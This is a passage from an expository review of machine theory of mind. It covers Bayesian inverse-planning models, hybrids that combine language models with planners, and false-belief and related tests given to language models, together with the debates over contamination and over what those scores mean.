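The observer can infer his belief in the same way. Suppose the observer is now confident that he prefers M, and initially considered it equally likely that he believed the chance of finding it was 70% or 30%. He would have walked round the building about 90% of the time in the first case and about 1% in the second. Since he did walk round, the observer can be about 99% sure that he believed the chance was 70%.

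The full model also represents what the student can see and how seeing it changes his mind. Write *S* for the situation, *V* for what he sees, *B*₀ and *B*₁ for his beliefs before and after he sees it, *D* for his desires and *A* for his action. Then

P(*B*₀, *B*₁, *D*, *V*, *S* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × P(*B*₁ | *V*, *B*₀) × P(*V* | *S*) × P(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

From right to left, the factors describe what was plausible to begin with, what he would see in that situation, what he would then believe and what he would do about it. Computer scientists call this kind of planner a partially observable Markov decision process. Because an observer also infers the situation, she can learn about places she cannot see. If the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes better than K.

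*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) argues only that observers expect people to behave roughly rationally, and attribute to them whichever mental states make their actions look most sensible. The account does not require people to be as rational as the planner.

### How closely the model matched people

Sixteen people from a volunteer pool at MIT watched the animations in the first experiment. On seven-point scales, they rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that L, M or nothing was in the far spot. The analysis covers 73 of the 78 scenes that Baker and colleagues made. They left out the other five because the student's behaviour did not fit their definition of rational. Leaving them out is reasonable for a theory about how people interpret rational behaviour, but it means the model was tested only where its main assumption holds.

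In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online looked at 19 paths taken by someone searching for a food cart. They knew how he ranked the three carts and that either of his two favourites might be closed, but they had to use his path to work out where the carts were.

The researchers compared their model with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

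| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either false beliefs or the effort of walking from the model made it useless for predicting what people thought the student believed. It also worsened its predictions about desires, which supports the idea that people infer beliefs and desires together.

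The movement-based model is a stronger alternative because it predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues object that its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. It also needed 10 weights fitted to the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, while the full model applied the same principles to both. Its weaker results for desires and cart locations are better evidence against it than its score for beliefs.

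The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because the model mainly got general patterns right. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Once the researchers took the type into account, the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no relation to people's desire ratings (0.07), which barely varied within a type. For beliefs, the model also captured some of the differences between scenes of the same type (0.28).

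Baker and colleagues say that their model describes what people infer, not the mental steps they take. A good fit therefore does not show that people run a planner in their heads.

### A network that learns from watching

Baker and colleagues wrote the connections between beliefs, desires and actions into their model by hand. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict what an agent would do from its past behaviour. ToMnet learned by observing simulated agents move around a gridworld, a small world made of square tiles.

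*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes how the researchers created a Sally-Anne test by swapping objects at varying distances from an agent, so that the agent might or might not see the swap. ToMnet had already inferred from the agent's earlier behaviour which object it preferred. It correctly predicted that an agent would carry on as before if the swap happened far away, and its predictions also reflected how well different agents could see. The researchers were most surprised that the results were much the same when they left all swaps out of the training data.

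This rules out the simplest explanation, that ToMnet had memorized what agents do after a swap. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that the network had implicitly understood that agents act on their own picture of the world, even when it is mistaken. But the agents in training always acted on what they could see or had seen, whether or not anything moved. The network could have learned what Ho and colleagues would call a predictive model, in which agents respond to things nearby and ignore changes further away. Such a model would also give the right prediction for a swap.

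Baker's planner needs no examples of students looking for lunch, but someone has to program it for every new setting. A network can learn a new setting by itself if it has enough examples of behaviour.

### Putting a language model into the calculation

Baker and colleagues could list every arrangement of trucks, but programming a planner for everything a person might do in a real kitchen would be much harder. Researchers have therefore built hybrids that use a language model for part of the task.

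*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's inferences with those of 100 people who watched a player collect keys from boxes and unlock doors to reach a gem. Participants guessed which gem the player wanted and rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." A language model was used only to translate each sentence into a logical formula. A hand-written planner did everything else, starting from a list of every combination of goal and starting position. The results correlated with people's judgements at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. An alternative model that assumed the player always moves closer to the gem scored only 0.17 for goals, because it could not account for detours to fetch keys. The player always knew what was in the boxes, though, so the experiment did not test whether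 the model could attribute false beliefs.

Language models have a larger role in *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 600 questions about videos of a simulated person looking for things at home. Each video comes with a written description, and each question has two possible answers. In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. The question is whether she has been trying to get a salmon or a plate.

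Jin and colleagues' program, BIP-ALM, uses GPT-4 to turn the text into symbols and treats the two answers as its hypotheses. A smaller language model replaces the planner and estimates how likely each of Karen's actions would be if she had the goal and belief in each hypothesis. For every action, the program divides the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under the other, then multiplies these ratios together. It also accounts for how plausible each belief is, given what Karen has seen.

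When Karen opened the oven, the language model estimated that someone looking for salmon was only 0.73 times as likely to do this as someone looking for a plate, so the evidence favoured the plate. Once she closed it, the ratio for the two actions together rose to 1.32, which favours salmon, and BIP-ALM got the answer right. Closing the oven therefore shifted the odds towards salmon by a factor of about 1.8, but a person would see closing it with a plate still inside as nearly conclusive evidence that Karen did not want a plate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's likelihoods are sometimes inaccurate.

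*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) added a second person. In one example, Kevin asks Jessica where a magazine is, and she sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. If she knows what is in the cabinet, she is trying to hinder him. The 900 questions ask what people believe, whether they mean to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. The paper's program, LIMP, describes everything in ordinary language and uses GPT-4o to estimate how likely each action and remark would be under each possible answer. In another example, a woman has just put a potato in the fridge when a man asks her where it is. GPT-4o estimates a probability of 0.01 that she would tell him the truth if she wanted to hinder him.

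### Who supplies the possible beliefs and goals

An observer using Bayes' rule can only compare the explanations she has thought of. The student at the food trucks might, for example, have just wanted a stroll before his Korean lunch. If she initially considers this as plausible as each of the other three explanations, and gives it likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.9, she will end up putting the stroll and the Mexican truck at 47% each. If the stroll never occurs to her, she will remain 90% sure that he wanted Mexican food, and she won't be able to tell from the calculation that an explanation is missing.

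BIP-ALM and LIMP avoid much of this problem because they take their hypotheses from the answer options in multiple-choice questions. Outside such tests, there usually isn't a short list of what a person might be thinking, so two other programs use a language model to generate one.

The first is from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*. Their program prompts a language model for a few possible values of each unknown, such as what someone saw or believed, and discards the unlikely ones. The language model then estimates the probabilities that the calculation needs. The program also chooses which mental states to include. It starts with a simple model and scores it by

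*U* = −*H* − α × (number of mental variables)

where *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, and α is a penalty for complexity. A 50/50 answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 answer has about 0.47. Suppose α is 0.1. If considering a person's belief moves the answer from 50/50 to 90/10, the score rises by 0.43, so the program keeps the belief in the model. If it makes no difference to the answer, the score falls by 0.1 and the program leaves it out. When the answer is still too uncertain, the program goes back to earlier events.

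This saves a lot of manual work, and Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several sets of questions. But the score rewards confidence rather than accuracy. If the language model misjudges how beliefs affect actions, adding a belief to the program's model could make the program more confident in a wrong answer.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) take a looser approach called thought-tracing. A language model goes through a story, separates one character's actions from everything else and infers what the character perceives. It then writes four guesses about what the character is thinking. As the story goes on, it updates each guess and rates how well it explains the character's next action, using one of six labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program converts the labels into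 weights. When a few guesses have most of the weight, it copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. If the guesses become too similar, it has the language model paraphrase them. Finally, the language model rereads the story with a summary of these thoughts added and answers a question about it.

Thought-tracing writes its guesses as ordinary sentences, so it can describe mental states that no programmer anticipated. But all four guesses come from the same language model, so they may all miss the same explanation, and paraphrasing a wrong guess does not correct it.

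### The cost of nested beliefs

The number of possibilities grows quickly when people think about each other. Suppose the student could have any of ten beliefs and any of three favourites, which makes 30 possible states of mind. An observer has to work out what he would do in each. Suppose someone else is trying to understand the observer, who could also be in any of 30 states of mind. If each of those requires working through all 30 possible students, there are 900 calculations, and another level would bring the total to 27,000. A program can reuse some of these results, but planning is hard to compute even for one person. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general, though approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

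They leave open whether their approach can extend to the complicated beliefs about beliefs that adults express in language. LIMP stops at two levels, and at the second it puts everything Jessica and Kevin have said and done into the prompt and relies on the language model to take account of it, rather than calculating what Jessica thinks Kevin believes. This takes a lot of computation when the story is long. Zhang and colleagues say that AutoToM can handle any number of levels, but each one still adds unknowns for the language model to estimate.

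Such models are also difficult to write down. In an example from *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), Zoe meets Ali at a bar and infers that Ali probably works nearby. The next day, Zoe uses this to choose where to look for Ali. A Bayesian network, which records how each variable depends on others, cannot represent this situation by itself, because Zoe's choice depends on an inference she makes. The paper proposes writing such models in a programming language called memo, in which one person's reasoning can contain another's. Memo makes nested models easier to describe, but a computer still has to carry out the calculations.

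Researchers also continue to work on networks that learn. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) converts Sally-Anne stories into graphs so that experimenters can control how many beliefs are nested.

### How much the added machinery contributes

The hybrids scored well above the ordinary language models available at the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Thought-tracing's score is for GPT-4o when it also wrote out its reasoning before answering.

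| Questions | Guessing | Language models alone | Hybrid | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, video and text | 50 | GPT-4V: 44.0 | BIP-ALM: 76.7 | 93.0 |
| MMToM-QA, text only | 50 | GPT-4: 48.0 | BIP-ALM: 71.7 | 82.5 |
| MMToM-QA, 200 text questions | 50 | GPT-4o: 56.5; o1: 76.5 | Thought-tracing: 69.0 | not tested |
| MuMA-ToM | 33 | GPT-4o: 50.6; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 56.4 | LIMP: 76.6 | 93.5 |

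GPT-4 made consistent mistakes that its overall score doesn't show. With text alone, it was right 97% of the time when someone was about to open a container that held what she wanted, but only 12% of the time when the container didn't. When someone opened a container and closed it again, as Karen did, GPT-4 inferred the right goal in 2.7% of cases. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 assumed the person must want something inside.

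The small language model LLaMA 2 scored 50.3% by itself on the text questions, no better than guessing. It scored 60.5% inside BIP-ALM, and 70.5% there after further training on simulated household activity, so the method and the extra training each added about ten points. But BIP-ALM also used GPT-4 to read the text, and GPT-4 alone reached 66.2% when its prompt included two worked examples. Without the extra training, BIP-ALM beat GPT-4, as Jin and colleagues say, when GPT-4 had no examples or one (58.5%), but not when it had two.

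The evidence for LIMP is clearer. Without inverse planning, its score fell from 76.6% to 55.3%. Giving GPT-4o a correct list of what everyone did raised its score only to 53.2%, so misperceiving the videos was not its main problem. Shi and colleagues suggest that language models are better at reasoning from mental states to actions than the reverse. A model that can write a convincing lie for someone who wants to mislead Kevin may still fail to recognize that Jessica is lying to him. Inverse planning breaks the problem of recognizing the lie into several easier ones.

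These programs only help if their assumptions fit the situation. BIP-ALM scored 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, about the same as guessing, because it cannot represent one person's intention to help or hinder another.

Reasoning models may need less of this help. OpenAI's o1, without any added method, scored 76.5% on the 200 text questions, well ahead of GPT-4o with thought-tracing. Thought-tracing does not beat reasoning models on every test, although Kim and colleagues say it outperforms them. On reworded Sally-Anne-style stories, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5% to 76.0%, while o1's best score was 73.0%. These results are from early 2025, so it is unclear whether newer models would still benefit.

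On the reworded stories, o1 at its highest level of effort correctly answered 97% of questions about false beliefs but only 49% of those about true beliefs. A system that had learned to answer every story as if it contained a trick would show the same pattern.

It is also unclear whether the language models inside the hybrids have theory of mind in the stricter of Hu and colleagues' senses. In BIP-ALM and LIMP, programmers supplied the rule for reasoning back from actions to mental states. The language model only had to estimate how likely an action was for someone with a given belief and goal, and it may be able to do this without understanding how beliefs cause actions. For instance, BIP-ALM represents a belief as a list of places where the person thinks an object could be. If the microwave is on the list, a language model might assign "open microwave" a higher probability just because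 the word "microwave" appears in the prompt.

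## False-belief stories given to language models

Most researchers give false-belief stories to a language model by itself, without a planner or Bayes' rule. The argument over what the results mean began in early 2023 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those models' scores are now only of historical interest because newer systems have replaced them, but the argument changed how researchers design the tests.

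### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to several generations of models. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, like a child of three and a half, and the second, from January 2022, solved 70%, like a six-year-old. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) reached 93%, the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind, which nobody had set out to teach these models, might have emerged as a by-product of their improving language skills.

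In 2024 Kosinski published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under a more neutral title, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. The scores were much lower. Davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20% of the tasks, and older models solved none. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, which he compared with the performance of six-year-olds.

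The revised version set a stricter standard. Each task now consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right.

In one false-belief story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The table shows the kind of true-belief stories that could be added to it, and how two simple programs would perform, one that always repeats the label and one that always names the contents.

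| Story | What Sam thinks is inside | Repeats the label | Names the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong and Sam can't see inside | chocolate | right | wrong |
| The label is correct | popcorn | right | right |
| A friend tells Sam what is inside | popcorn | wrong | right |
| Sam opens the bag and looks | popcorn | wrong | right |

A program that repeats the label would get full marks on a test containing only false-belief stories, but it would not solve this task. The reversed versions put chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label, which reveals whether a program simply favours the word "chocolate".

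Kosinski used two prompts for each story, so a model had to answer 16 correctly to solve one task. This is a demanding standard even for a model that rarely slips. If a model answers 93% of individual prompts correctly and its errors fall at random, its chance of getting all 16 right is

0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.31

By the same calculation, solving 20% of the tasks corresponds to about 90% accuracy on individual prompts, and solving 75% corresponds to about 98%. These conversions are rough because real errors probably cluster in the harder stories. But they show that davinci-003's score could fall from 93% to 20% while it still answered most prompts correctly.

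According to the newsletter article *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*, GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks with a mislabelled container and 60% of those in which someone moves an object. The meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues found that children do about equally well on both kinds, so GPT-4 might have reached its answers in a different way than children do. But there were only 20 tasks of each kind, and the difference between 18 and 12 correct answers could be chance.

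### Ullman's transparent bag

Ullman (2023) responded to the first version of Kosinski's study in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made small changes to the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and gave the altered stories to the same model.

In the original story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, so she should believe the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% when completing a sentence about what she believes. When asked what she would see on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100%, so it still had the actual contents right.

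Ullman then made the bag out of transparent plastic and removed the sentence saying that Sam can't see inside. Sam still reads the label, which says "chocolate", but she can now see the popcorn. What she sees should count for more than the label, so the right answer is "popcorn". GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

GPT-3.5 did better on another sentence about the same story, which says that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating whatever is in it. It preferred "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. So it completed one sentence as if Sam expected chocolate and the other as if she expected popcorn. Ullman had at first reported a failure on the second sentence too, then traced it to an extra space he had typed before "Sam finds the bag". The extra space led GPT-3.5 to prefer "chocolate", though it would not affect a reader who was keeping track of what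 Sam can see.

He made seven other changes, three to Sam's story and four to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer when completing a sentence about what the character believes or thinks.

| What changed | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sam can't read | chocolate | 98% |
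| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | where John left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | where John left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | where John left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | where John left it | 99% |

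The last change is the most telling because it doesn't require any new reasoning about glass or plastic. Mark put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suggests that the model may have picked up a pattern from Sally-Anne stories in its training data, in which someone returns and looks where the object used to be. The wording is slightly awkward. The story says that neither man knows what happened while they were away, so a suspicious reader might wonder whether somebody moved the cat again. But nothing in the story would make Mark think it was back in the basket.

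### Does a failure cancel a pass?

Kosinski argues, in Ullman's paraphrase, that if false-belief tests are valid, we should either accept that models that pass them have theory of mind or stop relying on the same tests for children.

Ullman first answered that the models did not really pass. If a machine solves a hundred multiplication problems like 5 × 5 and then completely fails at 213 × 261, it probably relies on a stored table, and an average mark of 99% would hide this. He thought failures on altered stories should likewise outweigh a good average.

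How much one failure should count depends on how easily a reader who does keep track of beliefs could make the same mistake. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a model tracks beliefs and that it just repeats labels. Both kinds of model would say "chocolate" in the original story, so a pass there tells us nothing about which one we have. Now say that a label-repeater answers "chocolate" for the transparent bag 95% of the time, while a belief-tracker does so 30% of the time because it overlooks the plastic. After seeing the model fail, the probability that it tracks beliefs is

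0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95) = 0.24

If belief-trackers overlooked the plastic 80% of the time, the result would be 0.46, and the failure would hardly matter.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story one step at a time, with each change testing a different explanation for the models' failures. They concluded that models often fail because they miss common-sense inferences, such as that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues spelled out such implications.

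This makes the transparent bag weaker evidence against theory of mind than it first seemed, but it doesn't explain the other failures as well. The story about Sam's friend states that Sam believes her, and the question about Mark doesn't involve plastic. Spelling out an implication can also lead a model that ignores beliefs to the right answer. Ullman found that GPT-3.5 was strongly influenced by a label that Sam reads at the end of the story. A model that relies on whatever it read last might switch to "popcorn" just because an added sentence says that Sam recognizes the popcorn.

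Ullman did not give his altered stories to people, so his results don't show how often people would fail them. Adults make mistakes on false-belief stories, as experiments described below show, but nobody concludes that they lack theory of mind, since they show it in other ways every day. Researchers should therefore compare a model's mistakes with those people make on the same stories, as Hu and colleagues also recommend.

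Kosinski's revised study also includes altered stories, the true-belief versions, in which a small change makes the character's belief correct. GPT-4 answered all of these correctly in three quarters of the tasks, so the weakness that Ullman found in GPT-3.5 was at least less general in GPT-4. But the weakness persisted in *A T-o-M test*, an informal post reporting a single prompt, where GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 completed the transparent-bag story with "chocolate", while Claude 3 Opus chose "popcorn".

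Ullman expected later models to pass his variants, and his second answer to the dilemma does not depend on their failing. We judge minds partly by what we know about what produces their behaviour. If a motion detector sets off a recording that says "have a nice day", we can ignore it, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words. So a test can be valid for children, who hear far less language than a model reads and probably work differently, without being valid for models. This seems right, but someone who takes this view can't be persuaded by any number of correct answers alone, and needs to say what other evidence would be enough.

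In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend learning from research on animals. Biologists have long tried to rule out simpler explanations before concluding that an animal understands another's mind, and have built their case gradually from several kinds of experiment. Pang and colleagues credit Kosinski with excluding some simple rules of thumb, but want further controls for other explanations, such as learned associations.

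### GPT-4 and 1,907 people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models from the GPT and LLaMA2 families with 1,907 people. Besides false-belief stories, the tests included indirect requests, irony, misdirection and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful or embarrassing without realizing it.

GPT-4 matched people, and sometimes did better, on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It also did better than people at recognizing irony, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B did worse, according to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*. The faux pas results are more interesting than those on false beliefs, where people and models both scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

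The GPT models had trouble recognizing faux pas, while LLaMA2 did better than people. Both results could be misleading. In an invented example, Anna tells Priya that the soup is horrible, and Priya made the soup. The story doesn't state whether Anna knew this, but most readers will infer that she didn't, because she would hardly have made the remark otherwise. A model asked whether Anna knew can lose the mark by answering that there isn't enough information, even if it rates it much more likely that she didn't. Another model can earn the mark by answering that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

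To separate these possibilities, Strachan and colleagues ran follow-up tests that varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. In the soup story, for example, Anna could watch Priya cook. The results suggested that LLaMA2 only seemed better than the GPT models, possibly because it tended to assume that people didn't know things. The GPT models could make the inference but were too cautious to give a definite answer.

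So the original test had produced a low score where the ability was present and a high score where it was absent. The GPT models' caution still matters, because anyone who asked one of them whether Anna had meant to be rude would get an unhelpful reply, even if the model could have worked out the answer.

### Stories with more layers

Models have also been tested on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other beliefs. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a 2023 study by van Duijn and colleagues found that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order Sally-Anne test but sometimes failed when the story was reworded or changed. Li and colleagues add that GPT-4 and some other models did better than children aged seven to ten on first-order stories, but that their accuracy fell on second-order ones.

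Street, Siy and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested models on sentences with more layers, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". They found that some models performed as well as adults.

A question with more layers of belief is not always harder. If Sally, Anne and Tom all watch the marble go into the box, and each sees the others watching, then "Where does Tom think that Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is?" has the same answer as "Where is it?", and adding more layers doesn't change this. To show that a model can handle five layers, a test needs stories in which each layer changes the answer, as the second layer does when Sally watches unnoticed through the window.

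### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. The classic false-belief stories appear in many textbooks and articles, so training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes them many times.

A small calculation shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 60% of the questions in a published test and guesses between two options for the rest. Its score will be

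0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

On new questions it would get 50%. Its score of 80% would look like a respectable degree of understanding, yet it would have none.

Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that Strachan and colleagues' study used many tests from earlier work, which GPT-4 had probably encountered in training. They contrast it with a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who wrote new questions. GPT-4 also did better than chance on those, but scored about ten percentage points below people. Kosinski also took precautions by having a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write his 40 tasks by hand.

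Researchers can also use a program to generate the stories, as ExploreToM does, to produce a fresh set for every new model. New names and objects prevent a model from relying on memory of a particular story, but it may still recognize the plot. If a model was trained on many stories in which someone moves an object without another character's knowledge, it may complete a new one correctly whatever the object is. Changing the plot so that the familiar ending is wrong, as Ullman did, is a better way to prevent this.

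That defence also weakens over time. Ullman was reluctant to publish a systematic method for generating variants, because developers could then train a model on its output until it passed, without anyone learning what the model had understood. In a footnote, he apologized for probably having caused this problem himself. His transparent bag example has since appeared in papers and online discussions, so a new model that answers "popcorn" may have inferred what Sam can see, or its training data may have included discussions of the test.

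Outsiders usually can't find out which, because companies such as OpenAI do not publish their training data. This is one reason some researchers prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download. Downloading a model does not by itself reveal what it was trained on, but some developers also release the training data, which researchers can search for a story.

### How far the statistics of language go

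In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models to see how much of people's success on false-belief stories a system could match by learning only which words tend to follow which.

One false-belief test has 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions. In one scenario, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. John either watches the move or is out of the room. The last sentence is either "John thinks the book is in the…" or "John looks for the book in the…". The versions also vary which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so a program that always names the first or last place mentioned will be right only half the time.

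For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places, using

log odds = ln P(box) − ln P(basket)

If a model gives "box" a probability of 20% and "basket" 5%, the log odds are ln 4, or about 1.4. A positive number means the model gives a higher probability to the place where John put the book, and a negative number means it gives a higher probability to the place where the book is now. The number should be positive if John was out when the book was moved and negative if he watched.

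In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log odds depended significantly on whether John had watched, always in the right direction. A model can meet this standard and still answer wrongly. If its log odds fell from 2 to 0.5 when John watched, it would count as sensitive to what he knew but would still predict that he would look in the empty box. Accuracy averaged 56.4% across all the models, not far above guessing, and reached 74.5% in the best ones. The 613 people in the comparison, who each read one passage, were right about 82.7% of the time. Among the models, accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

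Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. If people relied only on the kind of word patterns that a model learns, then knowing whether John had watched would not help predict their answers once the model's log odds for the passage were known. It helped a lot for all 41 models. People were responding to something about John's knowledge that none of the models had captured, even though the models were trained on far more text than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime.

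Word patterns did account for a different effect. People were more likely to say that John was wrong about the book's location when the sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks for". The models tended to do the same, and the size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models. A likely reason is that we seldom say "John thinks it's in the box" when we know it is. We usually just say it's in the box, so someone who reads enough text can learn to associate "thinks" with mistakes.

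A model that always treats "thinks" as a sign of a mistaken belief will do well on false-belief stories for the wrong reason, and badly on stories where the character's belief is true. OpenAI's o1 showed this pattern on the reworded stories mentioned above, though the wording may not have been the cause. A test made up only of false-belief stories would have missed the problem.

Trott and colleagues left out closed models because they could not know what went into them, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would do. They took their passages from a 2023 study. The passages were new then, but some of the models are more recent and might have been trained on them. If so, it doesn't seem to have helped much, since the best of them only matched GPT-3's result in earlier work.

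### GPT-5 and the four containers

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested a stronger model on a harder story. His paper appeared in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. He adapted a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom on the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what we know influence our judgement of what others believe.

Four containers stand in a row: blue, purple, red and green. Alice puts her violin in the blue one and goes outside. Her sister Beth moves the violin to the red container and then rearranges the row into the order red, green, purple and blue. The model has to assign each container a percentage for how likely Alice is to look there first, and the percentages must add up to 100.

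Alice has not seen the violin or the containers move, so she should go to the blue container. A model could get this wrong by choosing the container that now holds the violin, or by assuming that Alice will go to the left end of the row, where the red container has replaced the blue one. In another version, the violin goes into the purple container, which is not in blue's old place. In a third, the reader learns only that Beth moved the violin to another container. Comparing answers across the three versions shows how much they depend on knowing where the violin is.

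GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every version and at every reasoning-effort setting. GPT-4o gave it about 77% in the two versions that revealed the violin's location and 43% in the one that didn't. When GPT-4o was wrong, it either spread its percentages over the places where the violin might be or predicted that Alice would go to the old position. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, gave the blue container between 12% and 35%. It mostly seemed to answer a different question, about where the violin could be.

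The adults in Birch and Bloom's study gave the blue container a probability between 59% and 71%. When they knew which container held the violin, their estimate for that container rose by 11 percentage points, and by another 15 if it stood where the blue one had been. So GPT-5 was more accurate than people about what Alice should do, and it did not share their bias. Whether this is evidence for or against theory of mind in GPT-5 depends on which of Hu and colleagues' standards one applies. GPT-5 did very well if it only has to infer the right belief, but the missing bias is a reason for doubt if it has to use the same process as people.

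A model that lacks this bias and expects people to reason perfectly will sometimes mispredict what they do. Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict how the average person would answer, and it guessed 80–85% for the blue container, which was too high but closer than 100%. In about half of these cases, it cited research findings in its written reasoning, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those figures usually come from simpler experiments with two containers. GPT-5 had evidently learned about false-belief experiments from its training data and recognized this as one, despite the violin, the extra containers and the rearrangement.

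Not every model fails on altered stories as GPT-3.5 did. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded with the four containers, so the stronger models released since then can probably handle changes of this kind too. But one story in a few versions is not enough to show that they could handle every alteration.

### Beliefs that change during a conversation

In all these stories, the character holds one belief at the time of the question. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models can also remember what someone used to believe. In one of their conversations, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes he can do it the same day. The manager, Ben, tells him the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex believed before he learned this, what he believes now and when he changed his mind.

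The researchers had a language model play both characters. Before each remark, the model wrote down the speaker's thoughts, which the other character could not see. At certain points the researchers told the model to change a character's belief, so they knew in advance what each character believed at every stage. They then gave 5,794 multiple-choice questions to six other models or versions of models, none of them among the strongest available. Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

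On average, the six models were right 63.9% of the time about what someone believed after a change, but only 27.7% of the time about what they had believed before it. The models failed in different ways. LLaMA 3.3-70B, the best of them, scored 40.9% on earlier beliefs, while LLaMA 3.1-8B scored 12.1%. A model that had simply lost track of the earlier belief and guessed would get about a quarter right, so LLaMA 3.1-8B must have favored a particular wrong answer, most likely the new belief. Three-year-olds score below chance on the Sally-Anne test for a similar reason.

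Nguyen and colleagues see this as a memory problem, in which recent information crowds out earlier information. They point to similar effects in people, but did not test people on these conversations, so we don't know how large the gap would be for them. Language models checked the conversations and answers, and may have missed some faulty questions. The tested models answered 44.7% of false-belief questions correctly, so recalling an earlier belief was harder for them than inferring a false one, which is the skill most tests measure. A tutor needs to remember what a student used to think in order to explain where the student went wrong.

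### From stories to games

Sohail and colleagues compared 251 people with several language models in games instead of stories. In the inspection game, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned clearly less. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that reasoned about the player at one of three depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent's and did better than people.

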